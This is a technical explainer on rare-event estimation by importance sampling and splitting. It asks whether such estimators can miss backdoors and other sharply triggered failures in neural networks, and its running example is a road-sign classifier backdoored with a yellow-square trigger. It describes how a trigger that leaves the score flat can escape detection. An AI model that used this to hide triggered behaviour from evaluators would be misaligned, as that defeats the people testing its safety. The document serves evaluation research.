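# Can splitting-based rare-event estimators miss backdoors and other sharply triggered behaviors?

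## How splitting and importance sampling estimate rare failures

Rare-event estimation is the branch of statistics that deals with very infrequent failures, such as an earthquake bringing down a well-built bridge or a language model deleting a customer's files. The probability may be one in a million or one in a billion, so estimating it by counting failures would take too many trials to be practical. The two main families of methods are importance sampling and splitting. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and reweights each draw to correct for the change. Splitting breaks the small probability into a product of larger ones and estimates each in turn.

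A backdoor is a behavior that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Suppose someone trains a network to read road signs and includes a few hundred pictures of stop signs bearing a small yellow square, all labeled "speed limit". The trained network reads ordinary signs correctly, but it misreads a stop sign with the yellow square, the trigger, as a speed limit sign. For estimation, this is a rare failure like any other, except that the network may show no sign of it until the trigger is present.

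A network's failure probability is defined relative to a reference distribution of inputs (or outputs). The failure set is the set of all inputs on which the system shows the behavior being studied, and the failure probability p is the share of the reference distribution that falls inside that set. If the reference distribution consists of photographs from roads where nobody puts yellow squares on signs, then p for the yellow-square backdoor is practically zero, and an estimate of zero is correct even if the network is dangerous. Choosing a reference distribution that leaves out the relevant inputs is a different fault from estimating p inaccurately.

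### The cost of counting

The obvious method is to draw N inputs from the reference distribution, run the system on each, and divide the number of failures by N. As Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, point out, the accuracy of this method does not depend on the dimension of the input or the shape of the failure set, which could even be a fractal. The number of failures follows a binomial distribution with mean Np and variance Np(1 − p), so the relative error (the standard deviation of the estimate divided by p) is

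√((1 − p) / (Np)) ≈ 1 / √(Np).

A relative standard error of 10% requires N ≈ 100/p runs of the system, enough to produce about a hundred failures at an average of one per 1/p runs. For p = 10⁻⁴, that is a million runs. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) uses this example to explain why engineers look for other methods. For p = 10⁻⁶, it is a hundred million runs, and for p = 10⁻⁹, a hundred billion.

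If direct sampling finds no failures in N draws, then at 95% confidence we can rule out any p above about 3/N, whatever the failure set looks like. The faster methods lack this advantage. Zuev recommends direct sampling as a check on them because of this kind of robustness.

### Importance sampling

Let π(x) be the density of the reference distribution, and let f(x) equal 1 when x lies in the failure set and 0 otherwise. Importance sampling picks a second density q(x), the proposal, and rests on an identity that multiplies and divides by it:

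p = ∫ f(x) π(x) dx = ∫ f(x) · [π(x) / q(x)] · q(x) dx.

The right-hand side is an average over draws from q, so the method draws x₁, …, x_N from the proposal q, weights each one by w(x) = π(x)/q(x), and averages f(x)·w(x). An input that is a thousand times more likely under q than under the reference distribution π gets a weight of 1/1000. The estimate is right on average as long as q is positive at every failing input that π can produce.

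A Gaussian tail shows how much importance sampling can reduce the number of draws needed. Let x follow the standard Gaussian distribution, and let failure mean x ≥ 4.75, which has probability 10⁻⁶. If the proposal is the same Gaussian shifted to center on 4.75, half of the draws fail. A failing draw right at the threshold has a weight of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, and draws further out have smaller weights. The average weight of a failing draw is 2 × 10⁻⁶, and since only half of the draws fail and the rest count as zero, the estimate averages 10⁻⁶. Reaching a 10% relative error takes roughly 540 draws, compared with a hundred million under plain sampling. This reduction comes entirely from knowing where the failure set was before sampling began.

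The best possible proposal is the reference distribution restricted to the failure set. Under it every draw fails, every weight equals p exactly, and a single draw settles the matter. Unfortunately its density is f(x)π(x)/p, so writing it down requires the number that the method is supposed to find. Practical proposals approximate it, and two things decide how well they do. In Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, the relative variance of the estimate appears as

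(1/N) · [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ],

where r is the share of proposal draws that fail, and χ² measures how far the proposal, looking only at failing inputs, departs from the reference distribution's own proportions among them. In the Gaussian example r is one half, so the scarcity of failures contributes 1 to the bracket and the uneven weights contribute about 4.4. A proposal can make failure common and still do badly on the second term, by concentrating on some failures and almost never producing others.

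The weights are hard to keep similar when the samples are text from a language model. A language model writes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each drawn from a distribution that depends on the tokens before it, so the weight of a whole output is the product of one ratio per token. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 100 tokens, the weight is nearly 14,000. In this setting, Yang and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and estimate how often random sampling from the model leads to a given failure.

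### Splitting, one step at a time

Splitting can be run without knowing where the failure set is, but it requires a level function, which is a score s(x) that measures how close a sample is to failure. A sample counts as a failure when its score reaches a final value L. Different fields call the level function an importance function, a reaction coordinate, a performance function or a limit state function. For the road-sign network, a natural choice on stop signs is the network's output for "speed limit" minus its output for "stop", which rises above zero when the "speed limit" output is larger. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues used a score of this kind when they applied splitting to image classifiers in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018).

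With intermediate thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = L, the failure probability factors exactly:

p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

If each factor is around 0.1, a modest sample can estimate each one. Physicists had the idea in the 1950s. It was first used to study how particles pass through material and how polymer molecules fold, according to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014). The modern versions, adaptive multilevel splitting and subset simulation, choose the thresholds during the run. Here is one run on the Gaussian tail, with s(x) = x, a final threshold of 4.75 and 1,000 samples, which the splitting literature calls particles.

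1. Draw 1,000 particles from the reference distribution and compute the level function for each. The highest will probably lie a little above 3, so none has failed.
2. Sort the particles and set the first threshold at the value that the top tenth exceed, which will be close to 1.28. The first factor is 0.1 by construction.
3. Discard the 900 particles below the threshold.
4. Copy the 100 survivors at random until there are 1,000 particles again.
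5. Move every copy by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a procedure that takes many small random steps while keeping the particles distributed as they should be. Each step suggests a candidate x′ near the current x, accepts it with probability min(1, π(x′)/π(x)), and refuses it outright if its score falls below the threshold. A refused particle stays where it was.
6. Return to step 2 with the moved particles. The next thresholds fall near 2.33, 3.09, 3.72 and 4.26. In the sixth round about a tenth of the particles exceed 4.75, and the run stops.

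The estimate is the product of the factors. If 93 of the 1,000 particles pass 4.75 in the last round, it is 0.1⁵ × 0.093 = 9.3 × 10⁻⁷. The earlier factors are always 0.1, so random error in those rounds affects the thresholds instead. If a run's particles happen to have slightly high values, its thresholds are also slightly high, and it reaches 4.75 too soon, which makes the estimate too high.

Without step 5, the 1,000 particles would be ten copies each of 100 points, and the later rounds would add no new information. The size of the moves also matters, because large moves are almost always rejected, which leaves the copies where they are, while tiny moves produce near-duplicates. Zuev cites a rule of thumb that between 30% and 50% of candidates should be accepted.

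If a system cannot fail in the way under study, the thresholds keep rising slowly but never reach the failure level. Webb and colleagues therefore stop the run and report zero once the running product drops below a chosen minimum. That zero can be read as "below the minimum" only if the particles were moving towards failure.

For systems that unfold in time, such as a molecule changing shape, there is a simpler way to refresh the copies. The algorithm copies a surviving path up to the moment it first crossed the threshold, then simulates the rest with new random numbers. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2018) proves that a careful implementation of this version gives an estimate that is right on average for any level function and any number of particles. But the error in a single run depends on the level function,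 and it can be very large if that function is misleading.

### What splitting costs

If step 5 works perfectly, each round starts from N independent particles. A factor of 0.1 estimated from N independent draws has relative variance (1 − 0.1)/(0.1·N) = 9/N. For small errors, the relative variances of independent factors add, so six levels give about 6 × 9/N = 54/N. A 10% error means a relative variance of 0.01, which requires N = 5,400 particles per level, or 32,400 draws over six levels. Direct sampling needs 10⁸ draws for the same error. The thousand-particle run above would have an error of about 23%.

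In practice, particles are copies of one another and remain correlated after they move, which increases the variance. Beck and Zuev report that with well-chosen step sizes the variance is about four times the ideal, and that subset simulation still takes about 800 times less computation than direct sampling at a probability of 10⁻⁶. Choosing thresholds during the run adds almost no error. Cérou and Guyader proved that, under regularity conditions on the level function and the moves, the adaptive method has the same error for large N as one with the best thresholds fixed in advance.

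The advantage grows as failures get rarer, because the number of levels grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. The table gives the number of draws needed for a 10% relative error on a Gaussian tail.

| Method | p = 10⁻⁶ | p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Splitting, independent particles | 32,400 | 72,900 |
| Splitting, correlated particles | about 130,000 | about 290,000 |
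| Importance sampling, bell curve moved to the threshold | about 540 | about 690 |

Discarding nine tenths of the particles at once also takes more computation than necessary. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms in an Idealized Case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) showed that, in the ideal setting, removing only the worst particle at each iteration minimizes both variance and computation. Its formula gives about 20,500 draws for the 10⁻⁶ case, not counting the work of sorting.

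Similar results hold for harder problems when the level function is as good as it is here. Zuev ran subset simulation on the sum of two Gaussian variables with a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰. With 9,100 samples, it gave an estimate of 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰. Direct sampling with the same budget would almost certainly have returned zero. In that example too, a higher score always means a shorter distance to failure.

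### Where gradients enter

The methods described so far don't use derivatives. But random steps explore slowly when the input has thousands of dimensions, and computing a neural network's derivatives takes little compute, so several other methods use them.

One place is the candidate move in step 5. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm suggests

x′ = x + h ∇log π(x) + √(2h) ξ,

where h is a step size, ξ is Gaussian noise, and the middle term is a drift towards inputs that are more likely under π. The usual acceptance rule then corrects for the drift. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, built this move into a splitting method for small language models. Their particles are activations, the vectors of numbers inside the network, and failure means that a chosen token comes out as the model's top prediction. It would be easy to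 assume that the gradient in such a method points towards failure. It does not: the drift follows a distribution fitted to ordinary activations and keeps the particles plausible, and the rising thresholds alone push them towards the failure set. In the Gaussian example ∇log π(x) is simply −x, so the drift pulls every particle back towards zero.

Other methods do differentiate the system under test. *Stein Variational Rare Event Simulation* (2023) uses the resulting gradients to reach the rare event faster and more reliably, and cites earlier work in which gradient-based moves improved subset simulation.

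Gradients can also shape the proposal in importance sampling. Yang and colleagues adjust the weights of a copy of the language model by gradient steps until failures become common, then use that copy as the proposal. Failure is a yes-or-no outcome and almost every sampled output is a "no", which gives no usable gradient, so they use a smooth score that tends to rise when failure becomes more likely. If the failure is an agent gaining elevated permissions and then issuing a destructive command, the score might reward the command alone. A second term in the objective penalizes the copy for drifting too far from the original.

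A gradient can guide samples towards failure only where the score changes as the sample changes. Where the score is flat, the gradient is zero and gives no direction.

### The ideal level function

The theoretically best level function is the probability of reaching failure from the current state, which molecular physicists call the committor. For example, suppose a gambler starts with one coin, bets one coin at a time on fair flips, and stops when she is broke or has a million coins. If reaching a million counts as the failure, its probability from k coins is k/1,000,000, so the ideal level function is proportional to her current wealth. With thresholds at 10, 100, 1,000 and so on up to a million, her chance of reaching each of the six thresholds from the one before is exactly 0.1.

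When the committor is used as the score, two states with the same score have the same prospects. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset proved that, for random motion in many dimensions, the distribution of the highest score a path will go on to reach then depends only on its present score. It therefore makes no difference which survivor the algorithm copies. With any other level function, two particles at the same threshold may have very different chances of ending in failure. Cérou and Guyader's variance formula includes this effect. On top of the unavoidable variance, each round adds a term that measures how unequal the particles' chances of ending in failure are, and these terms vanish when all the chances are equal.

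Like the ideal proposal, the committor requires already knowing the answer, because its value at the starting state is the failure probability. In the gambler's case, the formula gives one in a million at k = 1, so no simulation is needed. For a language model, Yang and colleagues write the ideal score of a partial output as the average, over every possible next token, of the ideal score after adding that token. Computing it means following every continuation. GPT-2 Small, an early model, chooses among 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs. Training a second network to predict the score runs into the original difficulty, because ordinary runs produce only about one failure per 1/p attempts.

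Practitioners therefore use whatever score the system provides. An ideal level function for the road-sign network would rank a stop sign with half a yellow square above one with none, because it is fewer changes away from causing a failure, but the network's own output may be the same for both signs.

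## When splitting gives a confident wrong answer

A splitting run copies the particles that score highest on the level function, so it finds the failures that the level function leads to. If the level function leads away from the most common failures, the run can still finish normally and return a probability with an error bar, but the true value may lie far outside that bar. Engineers who use subset simulation to assess structures have studied small examples of this for about a decade.

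### A level function that rises towards the wrong region

The best-known example comes from Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are independent standard Gaussian variables. The system fails when x₁ ≥ 4 or x₂ ≥ 5, so there are two failure regions. The first has probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and the second 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which means that 99% of failures come from x₁. If we flip the sign so that a higher score means closer to failure, the level function is s = max(s₁, s₂), where

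s₁ = 0.1x₁ − 0.85 up to x₁ = 3.5, and x₁ − 4 beyond it,

s₂ = x₂ − 2.3 up to x₂ = 2, and 0.1x₂ − 0.5 beyond it.

Failure means a score of zero or more. Both parts of the score rise all the way to failure, but at different rates. Moving x₂ from 1.6 to 2 raises s₂ by 0.4 and makes the input only 2.4 times rarer, while moving x₁ from 1.6 to 3.5 raises s₁ by just 0.19 and makes the input 236 times rarer. Further out, s₁ rises faster. It gains 0.5 over the last half unit of x₁, while s₂ gains only 0.3 as x₂ goes from 2 to 5. So in the early rounds, most of the high scores are on the x₂ side, although most of the failures are on the x₁ side.

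The exact thresholds follow from the Gaussian distribution. The table lists them for a run that keeps the top tenth of inputs at each step, along with the share of surviving inputs that should be on the x₁ side.

| Probability of passing the threshold | Inputs that pass | Share on the x₁ side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | x₁ ≥ 1.65 or x₂ ≥ 1.62 | 49% |
| 0.01 | x₁ ≥ 3.73 or x₂ ≥ 2.33 | 1% |
| 0.001 | x₁ ≥ 3.81 or x₂ ≥ 3.11 | 7% |
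| 0.0001 | x₁ ≥ 3.89 or x₂ ≥ 3.89 | 50% |
| 0.000032 (failure) | x₁ ≥ 4 or x₂ ≥ 5 | 99% |

Runs go wrong at the second threshold. A run with 500 particles keeps its best 50 there, and on average only half a particle of those 50 should be on the x₁ side. If the particles were independent, 62% of runs would keep no particles on that side. The real figure is higher because particles that descend from the same copy resemble each other.

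Once a run has lost the x₁ side, it behaves almost exactly like the earlier run on a Gaussian tail, except that failure now begins at 5. The sixth threshold is at 4.75, and about 29% of the particles there pass 5. The estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.29 = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. This is correct for the x₂ region, but the probability of the whole failure set is 110 times higher.

The error bar is far too small to reflect the actual error, which is a factor of 110. The usual formula calculates the variance of each factor from the particles the run kept. For this run, it gives a relative error of about 34% if the particles are independent, or 67% with the fourfold increase in variance that Beck and Zuev report for correlated particles.

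*Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) reports 100 runs of this example with 500 particles per level. In 77 runs, no particles reached the area around the nearest failure, and the estimates were far too low. The other 23 runs tended to overestimate, because even one particle on the x₁ side makes up 2% of the survivors, when the correct share is 1%. The estimates formed two humps, with the true value in the gap between them. Hardly any single estimate was close to the true value, though the mean of all the estimates, 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, was fairly close.

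A larger experiment shows how many particles it takes to fix this. In *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, Kanjilal and Bect (2026) ran the same example 10,000 times at each of several particle counts, keeping the top fifth of the particles each time. In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation across runs divided by the mean. The direct sampling column is calculated as 1/√(Np), and the last column converts their root-mean-square error on a logarithmic scale into a multiplicative factor.

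| Particles per level | Evaluations per run | Mean estimate | Spread, splitting | Spread, direct sampling with the same evaluations | Typical error of one splitting run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2,386 | 3.46 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.07 | 3.6 | factor of 138 |
| 500 | 4,527 | 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.90 | 2.6 | factor of 78 |
| 1,000 | 8,428 | 3.21 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.92 | 1.9 | factor of 36 |
| 4,000 | 29,347 | 3.26 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.92 | 1.0 | factor of 5 |

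With this level function, splitting has no real advantage over counting failures, and its result is easier to misread. Direct sampling with 4,527 draws would usually find no failures, and a reader would correctly conclude only that p is probably below 3/4,527, or about 7 × 10⁻⁴. Splitting with the same budget usually gives a specific number that is wrong by a factor of about a hundred.

Breitung designed that level function to cause trouble, so real systems may not have scores like it. Another of his examples has a smooth, simple score, and the trouble comes from the reference distribution instead. The score rises with 1.5x₁² + x₂², and failure begins when that sum reaches 52. The first variable is Gaussian. The second is Gaussian up to 3.5 and has a much heavier tail beyond that, as engineers often assume for extreme loads. Near the center, the easiest way to raise the score is to increase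 x₁, so the particles move that way. But failure through the heavy tail of x₂ is far more likely, with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, compared with about 4 × 10⁻⁹ through x₁ alone. The first few rounds don't reveal the heavy tail because it starts further out than the particles have gone.

### Several failure regions and chains that cannot cross

Failure sets with several regions are common. Breitung quotes the reliability engineer Rackwitz as saying that multiple critical points are "not as infrequent as one might wish". Breitung tested subset simulation on a system that fails when |x₁x₂| exceeds 15, where both variables are again standard Gaussian. The failure set has four identical regions, one in each quadrant. Out of 50 runs, 9 found all four regions, 29 found three, 11 found two and one found a single region.

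Part of the reason is that the Markov chains reject candidates below the threshold, so a particle can only get from one region to another by jumping the gap in a single step. In the version where failure means |x₁x₂| ≥ 12, the first quadrant's failing point nearest the origin has both coordinates equal to 3.46. A particle there is 6 units from the closest failing point in a neighboring quadrant. If the steps are standard Gaussian, the chance of proposing a move into that quadrant's failure region is at most about one in a billion. Larger steps would cross more often, but the chains would reject most of them.

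A region with few particles can also lose them all by chance at the next threshold, even if its scores are as good as any other region's. After enough rounds, all the particles may descend from a handful of the original ones. Bréhier and colleagues show a 20-particle run in which all the final paths came from two ancestors.

Kanjilal and Bect ran the version with a limit of 12 another 10,000 times. Standard subset simulation again failed to reach all four regions, but with 1,000 particles per level its mean estimate was 1.44 × 10⁻⁶, compared with a true value of 1.33 × 10⁻⁶. A single run was typically off by a factor of about 2, far less than in the two-region example. For the four-region example, these results contradict Breitung, who expected the missing regions to make the estimate too low and thought that combining several runs would not remove the bias.

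In the quadrant example, symmetry keeps the estimate correct on average when one particle replaces another, because two particles with the same score in different quadrants have exactly the same chance of ending in failure. The two-region example lacks this symmetry, since a particle at x₁ = 3.73 is far more likely to end in failure than one at x₂ = 2.33 with the same score. Missing a region therefore makes the estimate too low when the region's share of the surviving inputs grows between one threshold and the next, as the x₁ side's share grows from 1% to 99%. Even in the symmetric case, missing a region leaves an incomplete list of the ways the system can fail.

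### Flat stretches

Where the level function is constant, thresholds cannot separate the particles. Suppose a run reaches a plateau that holds 1% of the reference distribution, and failures with a total probability of 10⁻⁶ lie on it. One in 10,000 plateau inputs fails, so 1,000 independent particles have roughly a 10% chance of including a failure. About nine runs in ten return exactly zero, which is known as zero collapse. The others return at least 10⁻⁵, ten times the true value.

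Flat stretches also produce tied scores, and mishandling ties causes a different error. Bréhier and colleagues tested this on a particle that drifts randomly along a line and has to reach the far end before falling back. Ties arise because a copied path often falls back without getting any further than its parent. The correct algorithm removes every path that shares the lowest score. A version that always removed exactly one path gave an average estimate of 1.4 × 10⁻¹² when the true probability was 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, a bias that averaging more runs would not have removed.

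When a run returns zero, the user at least knows that it found nothing. The situation is worse when the level function is flat around one failure region but leads to another. Suppose the reference distribution includes some signs with yellow squares, but the road-sign network also misreads stop signs in strong glare, and its "speed limit" output rises gradually as the glare gets stronger. A splitting run would move towards glare, fill up with failing pictures and return a believable probability for them. If the "speed limit" output doesn't change until the yellow square is complete, nothing would guide the run towards yellow squares.

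### Right on average, wrong in almost every run

For systems that unfold in time, splitting can mislead even though a careful implementation is unbiased (right on average) for every level function. It is unbiased because copying a path does not change the expected result. If a path has a 1% chance of ending in failure, and the algorithm replaces it with two copies that each count for half, the expected contribution is still 1%, wherever the copying happens. The level function only decides where paths are copied, so it affects how widely the estimates vary but not their average.

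An estimator can be right on average but far too low in almost every run, because a few huge estimates make up for the many small ones. This is called apparent bias. Bréhier and colleagues measured it in an experiment with two channels. A particle moves around a landscape with two deep wells, A on the left and B on the right. It tends to roll downhill, but random kicks push it about. It starts next to A, and they estimated how often it reaches B before falling back into A. It can get there by an upper channel, which passes through a shallow well, or by a lower channel, which crosses a ridge. The kicks get weaker as the inverse temperature, β, increases, which makes a crossing rarer.

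The experiment compared three level functions: the distance from A, the closeness to B, and the horizontal coordinate. Each run used 100 particles. The table gives the mean estimate over six million runs at β = 10, with and without the runs that had the highest estimates.

| Level function | All runs | Without the top 100 | Without the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from A | 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
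| Closeness to B | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9.1 × 10⁻¹² |
| Horizontal coordinate | 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹ |

When the level function is closeness to B, 100 of the six million runs contribute about 90% of the mean. Someone who did only a thousand runs would probably see no runs like these and would estimate a value near 10⁻¹¹. Even six million runs were not enough, since their mean is still twice the estimate from the better level function.

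The two channels explain the pattern. When the level function was the horizontal coordinate, 99% of the runs that reached B used only the lower channel, and their estimates averaged 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹. About 4 in 10,000 used only the upper channel, and their estimates averaged 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. The best measurements put the probability of the lower channel at 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ and that of the upper channel at 4.6 × 10⁻¹¹. A typical run therefore gets the lower channel about right but misses the upper one, which accounts for three quarters of the total probability. When the level function was the distance from A, about half of the successful runs used each channel.

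With the better level function, the distance from A, 38% of runs returned zero, because paths in the upper channel often got trapped in the shallow well just short of the final threshold. With the horizontal coordinate, only 8% of runs did. A low rate of zeros is therefore weak evidence that a level function is good.

A second experiment by Bréhier and colleagues separates the effect of having two routes from the effect of a very small probability. They varied one parameter of the landscape to switch between one route and two while keeping the probability about the same. With one route, all four level functions performed similarly. With two routes, the horizontal coordinate did much worse than the other three, which are symmetric between the two routes while the horizontal coordinate is not.

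Some apparent bias remains even with a perfect level function. Bréhier and colleagues describe what happens when the number of particles n grows while the probability shrinks as p = exp(−σ²n). If the algorithm removes one particle at a time, the ratio of the estimate to the truth approaches a log-normal distribution,

p̂/p → exp(σZ − σ²/2),

where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. The mean of this distribution is 1, but its median is exp(−σ²/2), so more than half of the runs give an estimate below the truth. For the two-channel problem with 100 particles, σ² = ln(1/p)/n ≈ 0.23, and the median run would be only 11% too low. With ten particles it would be about 70% too low. The typical run that used the horizontal coordinate was also about 70% too low, but it had 100 particles, so nearly all of its error came from the level function.

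The log-normal shape also affects error bars. Breitung ran subset simulation 500 times on a standard textbook example without any traps, and found that the estimates were strongly skewed while their logarithms were close to Gaussian. Even there, an interval of the mean plus or minus two standard deviations describes the uncertainty poorly, so he recommends calculating the interval from the logarithms instead.

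The theory behind the usual error bars assumes many particles. *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (2022) explicitly takes the number of particles to infinity before making the event rare in its variance analysis, and this order of limits removes the typical underestimate from the calculation. The paper adds that real runs are in this regime only when the level function is good enough for the particles to follow paths close to the most likely ones.

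### Conditions that a level function has to meet

Large deviations theory studies how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink and which path a system most probably takes when such an event happens. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1998) used it in *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting* to find conditions that splitting must satisfy to be efficient. The main condition is that the thresholds must be consistent with the most likely path to the rare set, whether the number of thresholds is fixed or grows as the event becomes rarer.

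The two-region example breaks this condition. The most likely failure is at x₁ = 4, x₂ = 0, and the most direct way there from the center is to increase x₁. But an input passes the second threshold if x₂ ≥ 2.33 or x₁ ≥ 3.73, and the most likely way to pass is to increase x₂. The run therefore favors particles that move in the x₂ direction, where few failures lie.

Meeting the condition is not always enough. Glasserman and colleagues also found that splitting often fails to be asymptotically optimal even with appropriate thresholds, which means its variance does not shrink as fast as theoretically possible as the event gets rarer.

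Dean and Dupuis (2007), in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation*, later studied the version of splitting in which the thresholds are fixed and every path that crosses one splits into several, so the number of particles can grow. Their condition for efficiency uses each path's decay rate, which measures how quickly the path's probability shrinks as the event becomes rarer. They showed that the number of particles stays manageable, which is a basic kind of efficiency, if and only if the level function, after suitable rescaling, never rises along any path by more than that path's decay rate. Mathematicians call such a function a subsolution, after the differential equation that the ideal function solves.

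Their second result is that, among the level functions that meet the condition, those that rise more between the start and the failure set give a lower variance. The best possible total rise equals the exponential decay rate of the failure probability. A level function can therefore be bad because it rises too steeply over a stretch that particles cross easily, so they multiply there without getting much closer to failure, or because it rises too little overall, so too few particles get through.

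Dean and Dupuis did not analyze adaptive splitting, which keeps the number of particles constant. But a steep rise over a stretch that is easy to cross should still cause trouble, because the copies made there replace particles from elsewhere. This happens in the two-region example, where the rise in x₂ from 1.6 to 2 is steep and easy to cross, and the copies made there replace particles on the x₁ side. In practice, checking these conditions requires knowing how improbable the paths to failure are, and people usually turn to simulation because they don't know this.

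### What the available checks can detect

Repeating the run is the simplest check. It works fairly well in the two-region example because about a quarter of the runs find the main region. If 77% of runs miss it, there is a 27% chance that five runs all miss it and a 7% chance that ten do. In the two-channel experiment with the horizontal coordinate, only one run in about 2,700 gives the very high estimate that reveals the upper channel. There is a 96% chance that a hundred runs would produce no such estimate, and it would take about 8,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

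It helps to look at the failing particles as well as the estimates. In about 1% of the two-channel runs, some particles reached B through each channel. The estimates from those runs looked ordinary, but a plot of the paths would have shown the second channel. It is also important to keep unusually high results, because discarding them as outliers, or using the median instead of the mean, removes the only runs that contain the missing region.

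Repeating runs can also use up the computation that splitting saves. A hundred runs of the two-region example with 500 particles per level need about 450,000 evaluations. The same number of direct samples would produce about 14 failures, nearly all from the main region, and would estimate p about equally well.

Bréhier and colleagues recommend trying several level functions and continuing until their confidence intervals overlap. Because the method is unbiased for all of them, a lasting disagreement shows that at least one has not had enough runs. At β = 13, the intervals for the three level functions still did not overlap after six million runs each, a correct sign that the results were unreliable. Agreement is less informative. Without their top 1,000 runs, the level functions based on closeness to B and the horizontal coordinate give estimates of 9.1 × 10⁻¹² and 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹. Someone who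 had tried only those two, with a moderate number of runs, would have seen good agreement between estimates that were both far too low. The comparison works when at least one level function leads to the missing region, but several scores calculated from the same network output may all be flat in the same place.

Another check is to plot the estimated probability of exceeding each score and look for kinks. Au and Wang proposed this in a textbook on subset simulation, for an example in which the particles move in the right direction but may not be spread widely enough to reach the failure region. Breitung objects that in his own examples the problem is the geometry of the failure set, which the curve generally does not show. The two-region example supports his objection. A run that has lost the main region and a run that has kept both regions produce the same kink, at a score of −0.3, where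 x₂ passes 2 and its contribution to the score starts rising ten times more slowly. The distinguishing feature is a flattening of the curve close to failure, where x₁ starts to determine the score, and it appears only if the run still has particles on the x₁ side.

Kinnear and DiazDelaO changed the algorithm to keep several groups of particles going. Their method, now known as niching subset simulation, takes pairs of particles and computes the score halfway between them. If the midpoint scores lower than both, the two particles probably belong to different regions. The algorithm uses these comparisons to sort the particles into groups, draws boundaries between the groups, and starts a separate run inside each boundary. In the two-region example, it can separate the two sides after the first threshold, while about half of the particles are still on the x₁ side. It found the main region in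 more runs than standard subset simulation did, though some runs still missed it. With 48 irrelevant input variables added, it still beat standard subset simulation for the same number of evaluations, but by less.

Kanjilal and Bect divide the input space in advance into bins, each covering a set of directions from the center, and give every bin its own thresholds. A particle with a low score survives if it is among the best in its bin. With 500 particles per level and a good division into two bins, the typical error in the two-region example fell from a factor of 78 to a factor of about 3. A bad division, which put the main region in the same bin as half of the smaller one, only reduced it to a factor of 76. They suggest choosing the bins using expert knowledge of how the system fails. Without that knowledge, the obvious choice is one bin for each combination of positive and negative inputs,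 which means more than a million bins for 20 inputs.

Another approach replaces the score with an approximation and refines that approximation where it matters most. *Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (2021) tests a method of this kind on the two-region example. The median run stopped after only 400 evaluations of the true score, but here too, most runs underestimated the failure probability at first.

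None of these methods would reliably detect a region that no run has visited. Niching forms its groups from existing particles, so a region without particles nearby does not get a group. Fixed bins do better because they keep particles in directions that standard splitting would abandon. But the particles within each bin still follow the level function, so they can miss a region of the bin that the function does not lead them to.

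Breitung concludes that subset simulation should be used only when a method not based on it can confirm the result. Direct sampling is the obvious candidate, since it doesn't use the level function. In the two-region example, 100,000 direct samples would have a 96% chance of finding at least one failure, and a single failure would be strong evidence against an estimate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. But this check works only for fairly probable regions. Direct sampling would need about 65 billion paths to have a 95% chance of seeing even one crossing through the upper channel at β = 10.

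## When importance sampling misses part of the failure set

Importance sampling can miss a failure region from the start if its proposal almost never draws inputs from that region, whereas splitting can lose a region that its early particles visited. Almost every run then estimates only the probability of the regions that the proposal reaches, so the estimator again appears biased.

### A proposal aimed at one side

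Suppose x has a standard Gaussian distribution and the system fails when x is above 4 or below −3. The upper region has probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and the lower region 1.35 × 10⁻³, so the total is about 1.4 × 10⁻³, and 98% of failures are in the lower region. A search for failures happens to go in the positive direction, finds the upper region and stops. The user then centers a Gaussian proposal on 4 and makes 100,000 draws.

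About half of the draws land above 4. The weight of a draw is w(x) = exp(8 − 4x), which is 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ at x = 4 and smaller for larger x. The run returns about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 0.7%. This estimate is accurate for the upper region, but the probability of the whole failure set is 44 times higher.

A draw below −3 would be seven standard deviations from the center of the proposal, and the chance of one is 1.3 × 10⁻¹². Only about one run in eight million would contain such a draw. Its weight would be at least e²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁸, so averaged over 100,000 draws it would raise the estimated probability to at least 4,850. The estimator is right on average only because of these rare, impossibly large estimates, and practically no run of this size comes close to 1.4 × 10⁻³. Direct sampling with the same number of draws would find about 138 failures, nearly all of them below −3,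 and its estimate would typically be off by about 9%.

If the proposal cannot produce the missed inputs at all, the estimate is too low even on average. This would happen with the road-sign network if the reference distribution included some signs with yellow squares but the proposal only varied the glare on signs without them.

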